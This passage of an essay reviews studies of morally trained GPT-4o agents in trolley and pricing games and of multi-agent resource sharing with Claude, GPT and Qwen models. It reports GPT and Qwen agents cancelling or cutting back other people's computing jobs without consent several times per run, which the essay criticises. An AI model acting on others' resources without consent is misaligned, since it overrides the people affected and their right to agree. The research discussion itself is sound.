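Lu and colleagues also asked the three versions of GPT-4o about an automated car that must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians. All three always selected sacrificing the passenger as the moral choice. The researchers then described a case with twenty pedestrians and two passengers, one of them the respondent, and asked how likely the respondent would be to buy a car that saved the most lives. On a scale from 0 to 100, the selfish model's average answer was 20 when the other passenger was a relative and 87.5 when it was a colleague. The *homo moralis* model's averages were 66 and 67.

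Lu and colleagues see this consistency as a sign of a Kantian rule that treats everyone equally. But GPT-4o answered 66 and 71 without the training, so the training can't explain much of the consistency. It also isn't clear that Kant would approve of the answers, since he leaves people some choice about whom to help, and sacrificing one person to save more people is more typically utilitarian.

In the pricing test, pairs of identical agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92, as in Keppo and colleagues' market. The researchers ran each pair three times with instructions that stressed long-run profit and three times with instructions that mentioned the benefits of undercutting.

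| Pair of sellers | Price, long-run profit | Price, undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without this training | $1.84 | $1.53 |
| Trained to be selfish | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Trained as *homo moralis* | $1.64 | $1.44 |

The *homo moralis* sellers were best for customers. Their formula should push prices up, although Lu and colleagues say the low prices are consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that could be universal. Half the formula's weight is on what a seller would earn if both charged the same price, and that is highest at the monopoly price. In a single round, two sellers who followed the formula exactly would charge about $1.71, well above the competitive price. The low prices must have some other cause. Part of it may be that the *homo moralis* agents tended to settle on a price and stay there.

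If the training had worked perfectly, the agents would have cooperated better with each other and been worse for their customers. An experiment can test whether a rule produces cooperation, and whether it still does when the payoffs or the opponent change, but not whether the players owed each other that cooperation. These sellers plainly did not owe it to each other.

### A separate agent for each person

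In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a case close to Loke's, of separately owned machines, with recent models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. In 77 scenarios, several people shared a limited resource. Either one agent served all of them, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other. None of the agents had a Kantian rule, so the results show what such a rule would have to correct.

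The single agent did better in all four settings. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them.

| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A night's computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
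| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the remaining setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

Selfishness explains only part of this. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders, the person's agent nearly always sent the request, but the agent that placed the order often hadn't received it yet. When the researchers blocked checkout until the ordering agent had read its messages, it honoured the request in 73 per cent of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed, compared with 46 per cent when those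 runs were repeated without the block.

At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The researchers then told every agent not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on what relatives said, and to make the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84. This suggests that a specific rule about what patients need can greatly improve results, and it would be much easier for an examiner to check than a general rule to cooperate.

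GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's computing jobs without consent an average of four to seven times a run. Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, so a consequentialist might approve. But if a colleague's agent cancels a researcher's job, she has a complaint that the total doesn't reflect, because she didn't agree to the cancellation. The agent might have freed the same capacity by asking first.

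Getting every agent to reason alike wouldn't solve all these problems either. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose which services to send requests to. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, while in others each agent saw a different one. Both conditions used the same numbers overall, and in two of the models the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both. Yet the groups whose members saw different numbers completed more requests. Like the two robots at the narrow passage, the agents did better when they didn't all do the same thing.

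Paliskara and colleagues had more success when they added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. When instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight with a lead did better than the single agent on the computing budget. Robots from rival firms have no such lead on a pavement, and the firms might not agree on one. But in the code queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one. This gives some support to Wright's view that a public authority should settle who goes first.
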